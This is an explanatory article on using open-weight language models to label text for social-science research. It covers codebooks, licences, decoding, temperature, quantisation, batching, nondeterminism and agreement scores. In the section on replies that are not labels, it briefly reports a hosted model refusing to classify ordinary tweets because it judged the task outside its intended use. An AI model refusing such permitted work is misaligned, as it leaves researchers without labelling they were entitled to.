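# Open-weight language models as text annotators when labelled data are scarce

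## Why researchers use open-weight models to label text

Text classification means sorting texts into a fixed set of categories, such as political and non-political, or a list of six topics. An annotator assigns each text its label. For a long time, annotators were people or small statistical models trained on human labels. Many researchers now use a large language model, a program that predicts how a text continues. They give it the category definitions and one text, and take the continuation as the label. If the model is open-weight, they can download it and run it on their own machines.

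In a project of fairly ordinary size, a political scientist has 10,000 tweets from American news outlets, wants to know which are political, and can pay for 500 human labels. The project first needs a codebook, the written instructions that define the category and explain how to label borderline texts. *Are Chatbots Reliable Text Annotators?* (Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues, 2025) provides one for almost exactly this category. It starts from Twitter's own rule, under which a tweet is political if it refers to a candidate, a party, an official, an election, a law or a court ruling. It then adds rules for hard cases. A politician's tweet thanking a primary school for a nice visit is not political, but it is if it goes on to call for good education for all. Tweets about international news count as non-political because the project concerned US domestic politics, a rule that neither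 a person nor a model would infer from the word "political".

Three student assistants labelled every tweet in that study, and one of the researchers settled their disagreements. This produced human reference labels, which researchers use to check a model's labels but which are not always right. Before the researcher settled the disagreements, the students' agreement was 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. That is high, but some tweets were ambiguous, meaning that careful people read them differently under the same codebook.

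If three people label each tweet, 500 labels cover only 166 tweets, but if only one person does, the researcher never learns where people disagree. The researcher also has to set aside some of the labelled texts as a validation sample, used only to measure how well the model labels. *Open-source LLMs for text annotation* (Alizadeh, Kubli and colleagues, 2024) advises labelling 100 to 250 texts by hand for this purpose on any new dataset or task. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) adds that these texts must stay out of the prompt and any training data, since otherwise the model's score comes out too high.

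### Three kinds of scarcity

"We don't have enough data" can mean several things, and a language model helps with them to very different degrees.

The project above has plenty of tweets but few labels, and the only obstacle to labelling more is the cost of reading them. Machine labelling makes most sense in this case, because the model can label the other 9,500 tweets at little extra cost.

A historian with 300 surviving letters has too few texts to support more than rough conclusions, and labelling them does not change that. Two people can read 300 letters in a few weeks, and Fang and colleagues concede that manual annotation can still be cheaper and more efficient for smaller projects when the hours spent on prompts and software are included.

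Even when researchers have labelled hundreds of texts, they may have few examples of the category they are studying because it is rare. Prevalence is the share of texts that truly belong to a category. In Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues' sample, 247 of 1,000 tweets were political, so 500 randomly chosen tweets would include about 124 political ones. If the category were instead threats against election officials, with a prevalence of perhaps 1%, 500 randomly chosen tweets would include about five. That is very few for training or testing a model. A model that misses two of the five might be missing anything from a small fraction to most of the threats in the full collection.

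### Two uses for a machine label

Once the model has labelled the texts, researchers can treat the labels as the final measurement and count them, compare outlets or put them into a regression. They can also use the labels to train a second, smaller model, usually an encoder classifier. This is a compact network of the BERT type (named after a model Google released in 2018) that assigns each text one label from a fixed set. When its training labels come from a larger model, it is called a student classifier. Researchers train one mainly because it can label millions of texts on modest hardware.

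In *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) suggested that cheap labels might allow researchers to annotate entire samples or build large training sets. Labelling errors cause different problems in the two cases. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 texts belong to a category, and the model finds 35 of them but wrongly flags 45 others.

If the researcher uses those labels as the final measurement, the published figure will include the wrong flags and put the category at 80 texts, or 8%, when the true share is 5%. Worse, if most of the wrong flags come from one outlet, the researcher will report a difference between outlets that does not exist. Fang and colleagues warn that such errors can bias later statistics even when accuracy looks high, as it does here at 94%.

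The same labels, used as training data, give the student 80 positive examples, 45 of which are wrong. How much this matters depends on the kind of mistake. If the 45 wrong flags have nothing in common, the student has no pattern to learn from them, and with enough examples it may become more accurate than its training labels. But if the larger model flagged every tweet that mentions a mayor, the student will probably learn to do so too. The researcher has another chance to catch the problem by testing the student on the validation sample before using it. Any errors that remain enter the results when the student's labels are used as the final measurement.

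### From ChatGPT to models on a researcher's own machine

The current practice took off in 2023, when Gilardi and colleagues had ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) label 6,183 tweets and news articles using the codebooks they had written for their research assistants. ChatGPT worked zero-shot, meaning it had the instructions but no labelled examples. Crowd workers, hired for small tasks through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, labelled texts from the same codebooks. Measured against the trained assistants' labels, ChatGPT was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers. It cost less than a third of a cent per label, roughly a thirtieth of the crowd price. The test was easier than it might appear, because the accuracy figures include only texts on which two trained assistants had agreed, which excludes many of the hardest ones. Even so, ChatGPT's accuracy in judging whether a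 text was relevant ranged from 59% to 83% depending on the dataset. Alizadeh and colleagues, a group that included all three of the original researchers, circulated a first version of their tests of open models in July 2023. They found that open models generally beat the crowd workers too and came close to ChatGPT. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues were later more cautious about both open and closed models.

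Many of these papers call their models "open-source", but most of the models are not open source in the strict sense. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who helped build one of the fully open families, explains the usual distinction. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, while an open-source model also comes with its training data and code, as the Allen Institute's OLMo models do. Few models meet that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

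To label text with a model, a researcher needs the weights to run it. The unreleased training data matters only because nobody can check whether it included the test texts, or even their labels. Gilardi and colleagues had to work around this problem with ChatGPT by collecting a new set of tweets from 2023.

### What local models offer, and what they cost

Privacy is the most clear-cut reason. Medical notes, interview transcripts and court files often come with conditions that forbid sending them to an outside company, so researchers who want to label them with a language model must run it locally.

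Cost is a weaker reason to use open-weight models than people tend to assume. At Gilardi and colleagues' 2023 price, labelling all 10,000 tweets through a commercial service would cost less than $30, compared with about $900 for crowd workers. Avoiding a $30 charge doesn't justify buying a graphics card. But a single pass over the 2.6 million tweets from which Gilardi and colleagues drew one of their samples would cost about $7,800, and every revision of the prompt would add to that. Alizadeh and colleagues list "no cost" among the advantages of open models, which is true for researchers whose university already owns the hardware.

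An important reason to use open-weight models is that a downloaded copy doesn't change, whereas a company can change or withdraw a hosted model without notice. Another team can therefore rerun the labelling years later with the same weights.

The last reason is that researchers who run a model on a local machine can read the probabilities behind its labels. Fang and colleagues explain that a language model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and the label is the continuation it produces. A researcher can therefore see that the model gave "political" a probability of 51% for one tweet and 99% for another. With a hosted model, the provider decides how much of this information users can see.

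The drawback is that researchers need hardware with enough memory to run the model. They can estimate the memory required before downloading it by multiplying the number of parameters by the bytes each one takes up. At two bytes each, 8 billion parameters need roughly 16 gigabytes and 27 billion need 54. Quantisation, which stores each parameter less precisely, can cut this to half a byte per parameter, so that 27 billion fit into about 14 gigabytes, plus some working memory. The largest models need much more. Meta released one with 816 billion parameters in October 2026, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it as the first model of its class to run on a desktop, meaning two linked Mac Studio computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. Fine-tuning, which further trains the parameters on labelled examples of the task,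 takes more memory than labelling does. Alizadeh and colleagues needed three data-centre graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each to fine-tune the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

Choosing a model that fits the available hardware can also reduce quality. Mozilla found that, on a general index of model ability, the best open model that runs on a single server scored ten points below the top, and the best one that runs on a single graphics processor scored twenty-three points below. It is unclear how much these gaps would matter for a yes-or-no question about a tweet, and they could matter very little.

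### Licences

Some open-weight models come with licences that restrict the use of the labels they produce as training data. Licence terms can differ widely, as they do between two well-known model families, Llama and Qwen.

Meta states in its guidance that nobody may use the outputs of Llama 2 or Llama 3 to train another AI model of any kind, which would include a student classifier. Alizadeh and colleagues recommend Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion) to social scientists, who may use the labels as a final measurement but, on Meta's reading, may not train a classifier on them. Meta dropped the ban with Llama 3.1 and asks for attribution instead. Under the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama outputs must put "Llama" at the beginning of its name. This rule applies to a student classifier posted online for other researchers,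 but not to one that stays on the researcher's own computer.

According to Lambert, Alibaba's Qwen models come under the Apache 2.0 licence. It lets people use, modify, sell and redistribute the model as long as they keep the licence notice, and it has no rule about training on the model's outputs. This makes Qwen the simpler choice for a project that plans to train and share a student classifier.

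Developers change licence terms between versions, so the licence of the exact release is worth reading. Google placed use restrictions on the first three generations of its Gemma models and then released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. Zhipu moved from the permissive MIT licence for GLM-5.2 to a custom licence for GLM-5.3. Most of the custom conditions concern companies with large revenues and will not affect a university project. Lambert also notes that courts have not tested many of these terms.

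### The models available in late 2026

The table lists the main families as of early December 2026. The licences are as Lambert gives them.

| Family (developer) | Recent release | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Qwen3.8-27B, August 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
| GLM (Zhipu) | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Custom |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, late 2026 | Custom for Kimi K3 |
| Muse (Meta) | Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Custom |
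| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | MIT |
| Gemma (Google) | Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Apache 2.0 |

Some of these models are too large for a single department to run realistically. Kimi K3.1 Pro has more parameters than any other open model, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion parameters, which is much closer to what a research group can run.

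The published tests used much older models than those available now. Alizadeh and colleagues tested FLAN-T5 (2022), Llama 1 and 2 (2023) and the small Llama 3 (2024). The newest open model that Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues tested was the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 (July 2024), and the strongest closed model in either study was GPT-4 (2023). Since then, the lag between the leading open and closed models has shrunk to about four months according to Mozilla, or two to five months according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of figures from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The best open models of autumn 2026 are therefore roughly level with the best closed models of that spring, which came out three years after GPT-4. Models that fit on one graphics processor are further behind, but they are still two years newer than any model in those tests.

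The accuracy figures in the older papers are probably too low for a current model, at least for clearly defined categories. Other categories may not improve as much. Fang and colleagues argue that the highest achievable accuracy often depends on how clear the concept is, how good the guidelines are and how far human annotators agree, and a newer model changes none of those. For example, it still can't apply a rule that tweets about a French election count as non-political unless the prompt includes that rule.

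## How a model turns a codebook into labels

Codebook rules reach the model only through the prompt, and a program must then extract each label from the model's reply before it can enter the dataset. Both steps cause errors that have little to do with how well the model understands a text.

Suppose a politician tweets: "Lovely morning at Hillside Primary. Every child deserves a school this good." Under Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues' codebook, the second sentence makes the tweet political. The researcher's program first pastes the codebook and the tweet into a template. *Magic Words or Methodical Work?* (McLaren, Cross and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical template, which starts with the category's name and definition, the permitted answers and an instruction to reply in JSON, a simple text format that other programs can read. Any worked examples come next, then the text to be labelled,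 and the prompt ends with the word "Response:".

The software splits this prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Here it might give 70% to "political" and 25% to "non", the first piece of "non-political". The other 5% would go to tokens such as "This" or "Answer", which would begin a sentence instead of a label. The software picks one token, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply.

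The last step is the parser, a few lines of code that match the reply to an allowed label. The reply may be "Political.", "Answer: political" or a paragraph of explanation, and a parser that searches for "political" will also find it inside "non-political". Cook and Song (2026) had the same problem with "positive" and "very positive" in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, so they made their parser look for the longest label first.

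### Replies that are not labels

Sometimes the reply contains no valid label. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025) asked nine language models to sort Croatian and Slovenian news articles into 17 topics and answer with the topic's number. DeepSeek-R1-Distill (2025, 14 billion parameters) invented labels for 8% of the news texts, and for 4% of the web texts in a separate genre task. Llama 3.3 (2024), Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Mistral Medium 3.1 (all 2025) did so for less than 1%. An encoder classifier can't make this mistake because it can only choose from a fixed set of labels.

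Newer models rarely give unreadable replies. In Cook and Song's tests of eleven open-weight models, the rate in the Gemma 4 family (2026) fell from 0.22% for the smallest version to 0.01% for the 31-billion-parameter version. Smaller models generally did worse, though some mid-sized Qwen models were exceptions. On 10,000 tweets, a rate of 0.22% leaves 22 labels missing, compared with 800 at a rate of 8%.

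A model may also refuse to label a text. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, found that OpenAI's hosted model GPT-5-nano sometimes declined to classify tweets when a prompt contained many of them, on the grounds that the task fell outside its intended use, so they added a standing instruction to comply. Broken formatting can be worse because it can invalidate a whole run. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* reports that two runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro failed completely at a high randomness setting, mostly because the replies were no longer valid JSON.

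The researcher has to decide what the program does with a reply it can't read. The worst choice is to record it as "not in the category" without flagging it. With 50 true members among 1,000 texts and 8% of replies unreadable, that default would lose about four members, besides any the model mislabelled. It would lose more if the failures clustered in the category, as refusals might when the category is threats or abuse. It is safer to store such replies as missing, count them, and run those texts again. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026), feedback from an automatic validator raised accuracy in all 13 runs of a task on Old English dictionary forms, by a median of 6.5 percentage points. A task with only a few permitted answers would probably gain less.

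### Forcing the model to answer with a label

With an open-weight model, the researcher can prevent invented labels altogether by using constrained decoding, which gives zero probability to every token that could not be part of a permitted answer and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. For the school tweet, it would block "This" and "Answer", which together had 5%, and raise "political" from 70% to 70/95, or about 74%.

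Some earlier studies found that such constraints made models less accurate. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that those studies had mostly changed the prompt or the output format at the same time. They prove that a constraint cannot make the correct answer less likely if that answer is permitted, because it divides the answer's probability by the share of probability left after blocking, which is never more than one. In their tests on mathematics and word puzzles, constrained models matched or beat unconstrained ones given the same prompt and format. For labelling, Cook and Song found that average accuracy across five datasets was 72.4% without constraints, 72.3% with them, and 71.5% when the constrained reply also had to be JSON.

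Constraints can, however, hide cases where the model was unlikely to produce a permitted label. Suppose the model gives 97% probability to the start of a refusal, 2% to "political" and 1% to "non". Blocking the refusal and rescaling the rest gives "political" 67%, and the output looks like any other label. To catch this, a researcher can save the total probability of the permitted tokens before rescaling, then read the texts where it is very low.

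Labels that span several tokens cause a different problem. One of Cook and Song's datasets uses five sentiment labels, including "very positive" and "very negative", which share their first token. If the model gives 40% to "very", 35% to "positive" and the rest to "neutral" and "negative", a program that always takes the most probable token will choose "very". If "positive" then gets 55% and "negative" 45%, the program outputs "very positive", whose total probability is 0.40 × 0.55 = 22%, even though plain "positive" had 35%. Multiplying the token probabilities for each complete label and comparing the totals avoids this error. Longer labels are then at a disadvantage because they multiply more numbers below one, so some methods also adjust for length. In Cook and Song's tests, these corrections changed average accuracy by no more than a tenth of a point for plain-text labels, though they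 could matter more for a codebook with badly overlapping names.

Researchers often avoid the issue by replacing the labels with single letters. This lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points on average across nine models, possibly because a letter carries none of the label's meaning. With Gemma 4 31B, the most accurate model tested, accuracy fell by only 0.4 points when both versions used constrained JSON. Full label names are the better default for a small model, but the choice matters less for a strong one.

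### Temperature and quantisation

Temperature controls how the program picks a token from the probabilities. At temperature 1, it draws a token at random according to those probabilities. Other settings raise each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature and then rescale. With two labels at 70% and 30%, a temperature of 0.5 makes them 84% and 16%, and a temperature of 2 makes them 60% and 40%. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

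Newer evidence suggests that temperature matters little for annotation quality within the normal range. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, DeepSeek V4-Pro's accuracy improved only modestly between temperatures of 0 and 1, and the failed runs were at 1.5. Fang and colleagues had earlier considered temperature the most influential setting and recommended trying several values on a small validation subset.

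Temperature matters more for consistency, and its effect varies by model. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) describes a test in which seven open models labelled 100 texts from each of 14 studies ten times at temperature 1. Llama 3.1 8B (2024) and GPT-OSS 20B (2025) changed their labels most often, while Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 were much more stable. Researchers with spare computing time can run each text several times and take the most common label. Otherwise, temperature zero is the sensible choice for a model that answers with the label directly.

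It is harder to get the same output on every run from models that write out their reasoning before answering, because greedy decoding can make long text repetitive and some hosted models don't allow a temperature of zero. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) used greedy decoding for ordinary open-weight models but kept the default temperature of 1.0 for reasoning models.

Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits, which changes the probabilities the model gives each label. A 16-bit parameter can take 65,536 values, and a 4-bit one can take 16. The software reduces the rounding error by dividing the parameters into small blocks and storing a scale for each block, but the remaining errors still affect the output. A tweet that the model rates 99% likely to be "political" will almost certainly keep its label, while one at 51% may not. The validation sample therefore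 has to go through the same quantised file that will label the full collection, because a good score for the 16-bit version doesn't guarantee one for the 4-bit version.

### How much the choice of model matters

McLaren and colleagues tried to measure how much these decisions affect the labels. They ran six open-weight models, all quantised to about 4 bits, on the same type of graphics processor. They also tested smaller and larger versions of three model families, from 270 million to 70 billion parameters, and compared three prompt styles and prompts with and without examples. They mostly varied one choice at a time, so the study cannot show, for instance, whether the effect of prompt style depends on model size. They ran each condition once and used the default temperatures, which ranged from 0.6 to 1.0.

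The models labelled four sets of political texts:

- 1,110 contributions to debates among EU finance ministers, rated from 1 (full approval of the proposal) to 5 (full disapproval)
- 1,037 sentences from the European Parliament, labelled for whether they mention environmental damage and, if so, how near or distant it seems
- 420 newspaper extracts, labelled positive or negative about the US economy
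- 4,165 speeches from New Zealand's parliament, sorted into eight topics

Each table cell gives accuracy, then macro F1, for prompts without examples. A category's F1 combines the share of its texts that the model found with the share of the model's assignments to that category that were correct. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of these scores across categories.

| Model | Approval | Environment | Economy | Topic |
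|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 70B (2025) | 0.414 / 0.357 | 0.948 / 0.393 | 0.743 / 0.735 | 0.496 / 0.234 |
| GPT-OSS 20B (2025) | 0.477 / 0.427 | 0.935 / 0.699 | 0.719 / 0.700 | 0.496 / 0.359 |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 0.413 / 0.378 | 0.893 / 0.678 | 0.729 / 0.714 | 0.448 / 0.169 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 0.473 / 0.434 | 0.848 / 0.490 | 0.740 / 0.488 | 0.431 / 0.146 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B (2024) | 0.403 / 0.380 | 0.941 / 0.687 | 0.733 / 0.365 | 0.413 / 0.175 |
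| Qwen 3 32B (2025) | 0.461 / 0.419 | 0.925 / 0.720 | 0.726 / 0.721 | 0.507 / 0.304 |

The study mainly concludes that no model or prompt is best everywhere, because their effects vary by task. This conclusion rests mostly on macro F1 scores, some of which look odd. Qwen 2.5 labelled 73.3% of the newspaper extracts correctly, so its macro F1 should be near 0.73 on a fairly balanced two-way task, but the published figure is exactly half that.

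Invented labels would explain the low macro F1. If the evaluation software counted two invented labels as extra categories, each would score zero, and the average would be (0.73 + 0.73 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.365. Llama 3.1's score of 0.488 on the same task fits one extra category, which a single stray reply is enough to create. The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, which invented labels for 8% of the South Slavic news texts, has an accuracy of 0.686 on this task but a macro F1 of 0.069. It would take roughly eighteen invented labels to lower the macro F1 that far.

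If this explanation is right, many of the large swings in F1 come from formatting problems, which a stricter parser or constrained decoding would fix. Accuracy is then a better measure than F1, except on the environment task, where 89% of sentences mention no damage and a model could score well by nearly always answering "no".

The most accurate model varies by task. GPT-OSS leads on approval, DeepSeek-R1 on the environment and the economy, and Qwen 3 on topics. But only 2.4 points separate the six models on the economy task, and with 420 texts the sampling error on each figure is about 2 points, so that ranking could easily be due to chance. The gap on topics is 9 points over ten times as many texts, which is much less likely to be due to chance. Qwen 2.5, the largest of the six, came last on topics, while the much smaller Qwen 3 came first.

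None of the models did well on approval, where always answering "1" would be right 37% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance and here counts near misses as partly right, was 0.54 to 0.61 for the models and 0.82 between human coders.

### Where mid-sized models match larger ones

Averaging McLaren and colleagues' published figures over the four tasks gives a rough picture of the effect of size.

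| Model | Mean accuracy | Mean macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.569 | 0.405 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.633 | 0.502 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.621 | 0.485 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.654 | 0.368 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.651 | 0.469 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.655 | 0.541 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.626 | 0.403 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.621 | 0.181 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.647 | 0.229 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.650 | 0.430 |

Gemma 3 12B matched or slightly beat the 27B version on three of the four tasks, with its clearest lead on approval (45.3% against 41.3%). Qwen 3 4B was about as accurate as the 32B version. McLaren and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-R1 peaked at 8B and then dropped sharply, but the drop is almost entirely in F1. Accuracy stayed within three points from 8B upwards.

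The very small 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 got 0.3% of the topics right, far below chance for eight labels, so most of its replies probably weren't valid labels. For these tasks and model families, accuracy rose steeply up to somewhere between 4 and 12 billion parameters and then levelled off. This pattern won't hold everywhere. In Cook and Song's newer tests, Gemma 4 31B averaged about 80% and Qwen 3.5 9B about 75%, though the two models also come from different families.

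Size is also a poor guide to how much energy and time a model needs. DeepSeek-R1 70B used about twenty times as much energy as Llama 3.1, which has the same number of parameters, and took by far the longest to reply. Gemma 3 27B used less energy than the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1.

### Examples, personas and step-by-step reasoning

Adding the codebook's examples to the prompt helped less than common advice suggests. Average accuracy fell for all six models, by 0.1 to 3.5 points. The drop was most consistent on topics, where every model did worse. This may be partly because the topic examples were single sentences or fragments from party manifestos, such as "and Iraqis allowed their self-determination", while the texts to label were whole speeches. On approval, however, five of the six models agreed more closely with the human ratings, as measured by alpha.

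McLaren and colleagues found the largest gain from examples with DeepSeek-R1, whose F1 on the environment task rose from 0.39 to 0.68. Its accuracy fell slightly, from 94.8% to 93.7%. The examples probably showed the model how to format its answer without improving its judgement.

The persona prompt added a sentence before the instructions, stating that the model was an expert political scientist and experienced annotator. Average accuracy over all models and tasks rose by a negligible 0.2 points. In the worst individual result, however, Llama 3.1's accuracy on the environment task fell from 78.7% to 70.6%, and its chance-corrected agreement also fell.

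Asking for step-by-step reasoning did somewhat better, with an average gain of about 1.4 points. On topics, the three models that don't reason by default gained between 4 and 7 points. The three that do changed by 1.5 points or less, which makes sense because they already write out their reasoning. But Gemma 3 lost 5 points on the environment task. Its gain on topics only partly reversed the loss from adding examples, leaving it less accurate than with the plain prompt that had no examples.

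McLaren and colleagues advise comparing models first, with a plain prompt and no examples, then trying examples on the best one, and changing the prompt style only if the results are still not good enough. This order is sound whichever score one uses. Anyone who revises the prompt repeatedly should keep a separate set of human-labelled texts for the final check, because each revision fits the prompt more closely to the validation sample.

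### Putting many texts in one prompt

The program normally sends the whole codebook with every text. With a 1,000-token codebook and 50-token tweets, the model reads 1,050 tokens per label. Putting 25 tweets in one prompt means sending the codebook once for all of them, which cuts this to 90 tokens per label, a saving of 91%. The saving is much smaller for long texts, and would be 48% for 1,000-token speeches.

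Pipal and colleagues varied the number of tweets per prompt from 1 to 1,000, using eight hosted models and 3,962 tweets that Gilardi and colleagues had collected. For six of the eight models, accuracy with 100 tweets per prompt was within 2 points of accuracy with one, and the cost was about 84% lower. Quality began to fall for some models at 250 tweets per prompt. The Google and Alibaba models lost 3 to 4 points by 1,000, while OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost between 27 and 36 points at 250 or more and gave many unreadable replies. GPT-5-nano's quality had already begun to fall at five tweets per prompt.

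The effect also varied by task. Relevance judgements suffered most, with most models losing 5 to 9 points when a prompt held 1,000 tweets. Several models became more accurate at labelling topics, perhaps because the other tweets in the prompt helped show where the category boundaries lay. This finding is fragile, because the topic task had only 611 tweets, so at the 1,000-tweet setting a single reply produced the whole result.

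A prompt can also contain several questions about each tweet. With up to ten questions, seven of the eight models stayed within 2.2 points of their single-question accuracy. With 25, those seven lost between 1.6 and 6.1 points. To test whether prompt length caused the loss, Pipal and colleagues padded a four-question prompt with background text until it was as long as the 25-question one. Accuracy stayed at the four-question level, so the extra questions caused the loss.

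These results come from short English tweets and hosted models, and they matter less to someone running a model locally, who pays no per-token fee. Common serving software can also process the codebook once and reuse the result for each new text. This gives much of the saving from grouping texts while keeping them separate. Grouping also adds a kind of error. If the model returns a list of 25 labels and skips the fourth tweet, every later label is matched to the wrong tweet. Giving each tweet an identifier and asking the model to return it with the label makes this error easy to detect.

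### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same labels

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, so the same model and prompt usually give the same label. The label can still vary because computers round numbers when adding them, and the order of addition affects the result.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show how the order of addition can change a sum, using 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16, a common 16-bit format. BF16 can represent 1.0 and 1.0078 but nothing in between. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1.0 to that gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 first gives 1.0016, which rounds to 1.0, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1.0. A language model performs billions of such additions for every token.

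The order of additions can change because a graphics processor usually handles several prompts at once. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that fast software chooses the order to suit the size of the group, so the same tweet can get slightly different probabilities alone and alongside others. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adds that rounding alone does not fully explain the differences, since many of these calculations give identical results when the group's size and shape stay the same. On a shared server, the group's size and shape depend on who else is using the server.

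Such tiny differences matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another. Everything after that word can then differ. This can happen at one or two places in a reply that is only a label, but at thousands in a long chain of reasoning. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) demonstrates this with Qwen3-8B. When a prompt was processed in a group of eight, the reply differed from the 58th token onward from the reply to the same prompt processed alone. The replies in groups of 32 and 128 matched the reply to the prompt processed alone.

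Yuan and colleagues measured the effect by running four models on mathematics and programming problems under twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and group size. In BF16, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points for two ordinary models on three of the tests, and it reached 9 points for one reasoning model on a competition mathematics test. Using 32-bit numbers almost eliminated the variation but required more memory or slowed computation.

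None of these studies counted how many one-word labels change between runs. The number is probably small for texts that aren't close to a boundary, and a researcher using a local machine can reduce it further by keeping the hardware, software and group size fixed. Researchers can easily check for changes by running the validation sample twice and comparing the labels, but a brief check may not be enough. In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), a test on a single simple task gave identical output twice, but in the full study of tool use in Polish, only 100 of 180 pairs of repeated runs matched exactly.

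Even perfectly repeatable labels can depend on arbitrary choices in how the task is set up. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) compared several defensible designs for the same labelling task on 3,000 tweets. The choice of design changed the results by up to 5.7 percentage points for language models and 3.3 for people. Running the same prompt again would not reveal this effect.

### What to record

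To repeat a run, another team needs the exact prompt, including any examples, and the exact model file with its quantisation. It also needs the temperature, the random seed, and the top-k and top-p settings, two common cut-offs that remove unlikely tokens before the draw. McLaren and colleagues ask researchers to report most of these, as well as the hardware, the serving software, and the time and energy used. The team also needs the group size and the parser's code, since either can change a label.

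A model's name alone isn't enough to identify it. McLaren and colleagues downloaded several sizes of DeepSeek-R1 through Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. The download names didn't show that the 8B and 70B versions were modified Llama models and the 14B and 32B versions were modified Qwen models, and the researchers learned this only after seeing odd results.

Software can do much of the record-keeping. CodeBook Lab, a free package by McLaren, creates a dated folder for each run that contains the settings, the label for each text, the scores and the timing. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends archiving the raw outputs as well. These take up little space, and a researcher who later finds a bug in the parser can use them to correct the labels without rerunning the model.

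## How agreement with human labels is measured

When there is only one category, and each text is either in it or not, a comparison of the model's labels with the human reference labels fits into a table with four cells. For the earlier example of 1,000 texts with 50 members, the table looks like this:

| | Model: in the category | Model: not in it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: in the category | 35 | 15 | 50 |
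| Human: not in it | 45 | 905 | 950 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The model found 35 members, the true positives (TP), and missed 15, the false negatives (FN). It wrongly flagged 45 texts, the false positives (FP), and correctly left out 905, the true negatives (TN). The usual scores are all calculated from these four numbers, but they range from 0.44 to 0.95. Scores vary similarly on real data. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) reports that ten Hove and colleagues applied 20 agreement indices to the same datasets in 2018 and got significantly different results.

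### Scores that take the human labels as correct

The simplest scores treat the human label as right and count the model's mistakes.

| Score | Formula | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all texts | 940/1,000 = 0.94 | How often the model's label matches the human one |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 35/50 = 0.70 | How many of the members the model finds |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 905/950 = 0.95 | How many of the non-members it leaves out |
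| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 35/80 = 0.44 | How many of the flagged texts are members |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 70/130 = 0.54 | Recall and precision combined |

Accuracy is high mainly because 905 of the 940 correct labels are for texts outside the category. The model does much worse on the category itself, since more than half of the texts it flags don't belong there. Low precision may be tolerable if someone will read every flagged text anyway, because that person will catch the false alarms, though not the 15 texts the model missed.

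F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which is closer to the lower of the two than their ordinary average is. It leaves out true negatives, so if the researcher added 10,000 cake recipes to the collection and the model correctly labelled them all negative, accuracy would rise from 94% to 99.5% but F1 would still be 0.54.

With several categories, each has its own F1, and the researcher must choose how to average them. Suppose 1,000 news articles include 700 about the economy, 250 about health and 50 about defence, and the model's F1 scores are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.30. Macro F1 is the plain average, 0.67. Weighted F1 multiplies each score by the category's share of the texts, which gives 0.85, so the low score on defence barely affects the result. Macro F1 is the better choice when the small categories matter as much as the large ones, though a few texts in a small category can then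 change the score a lot.

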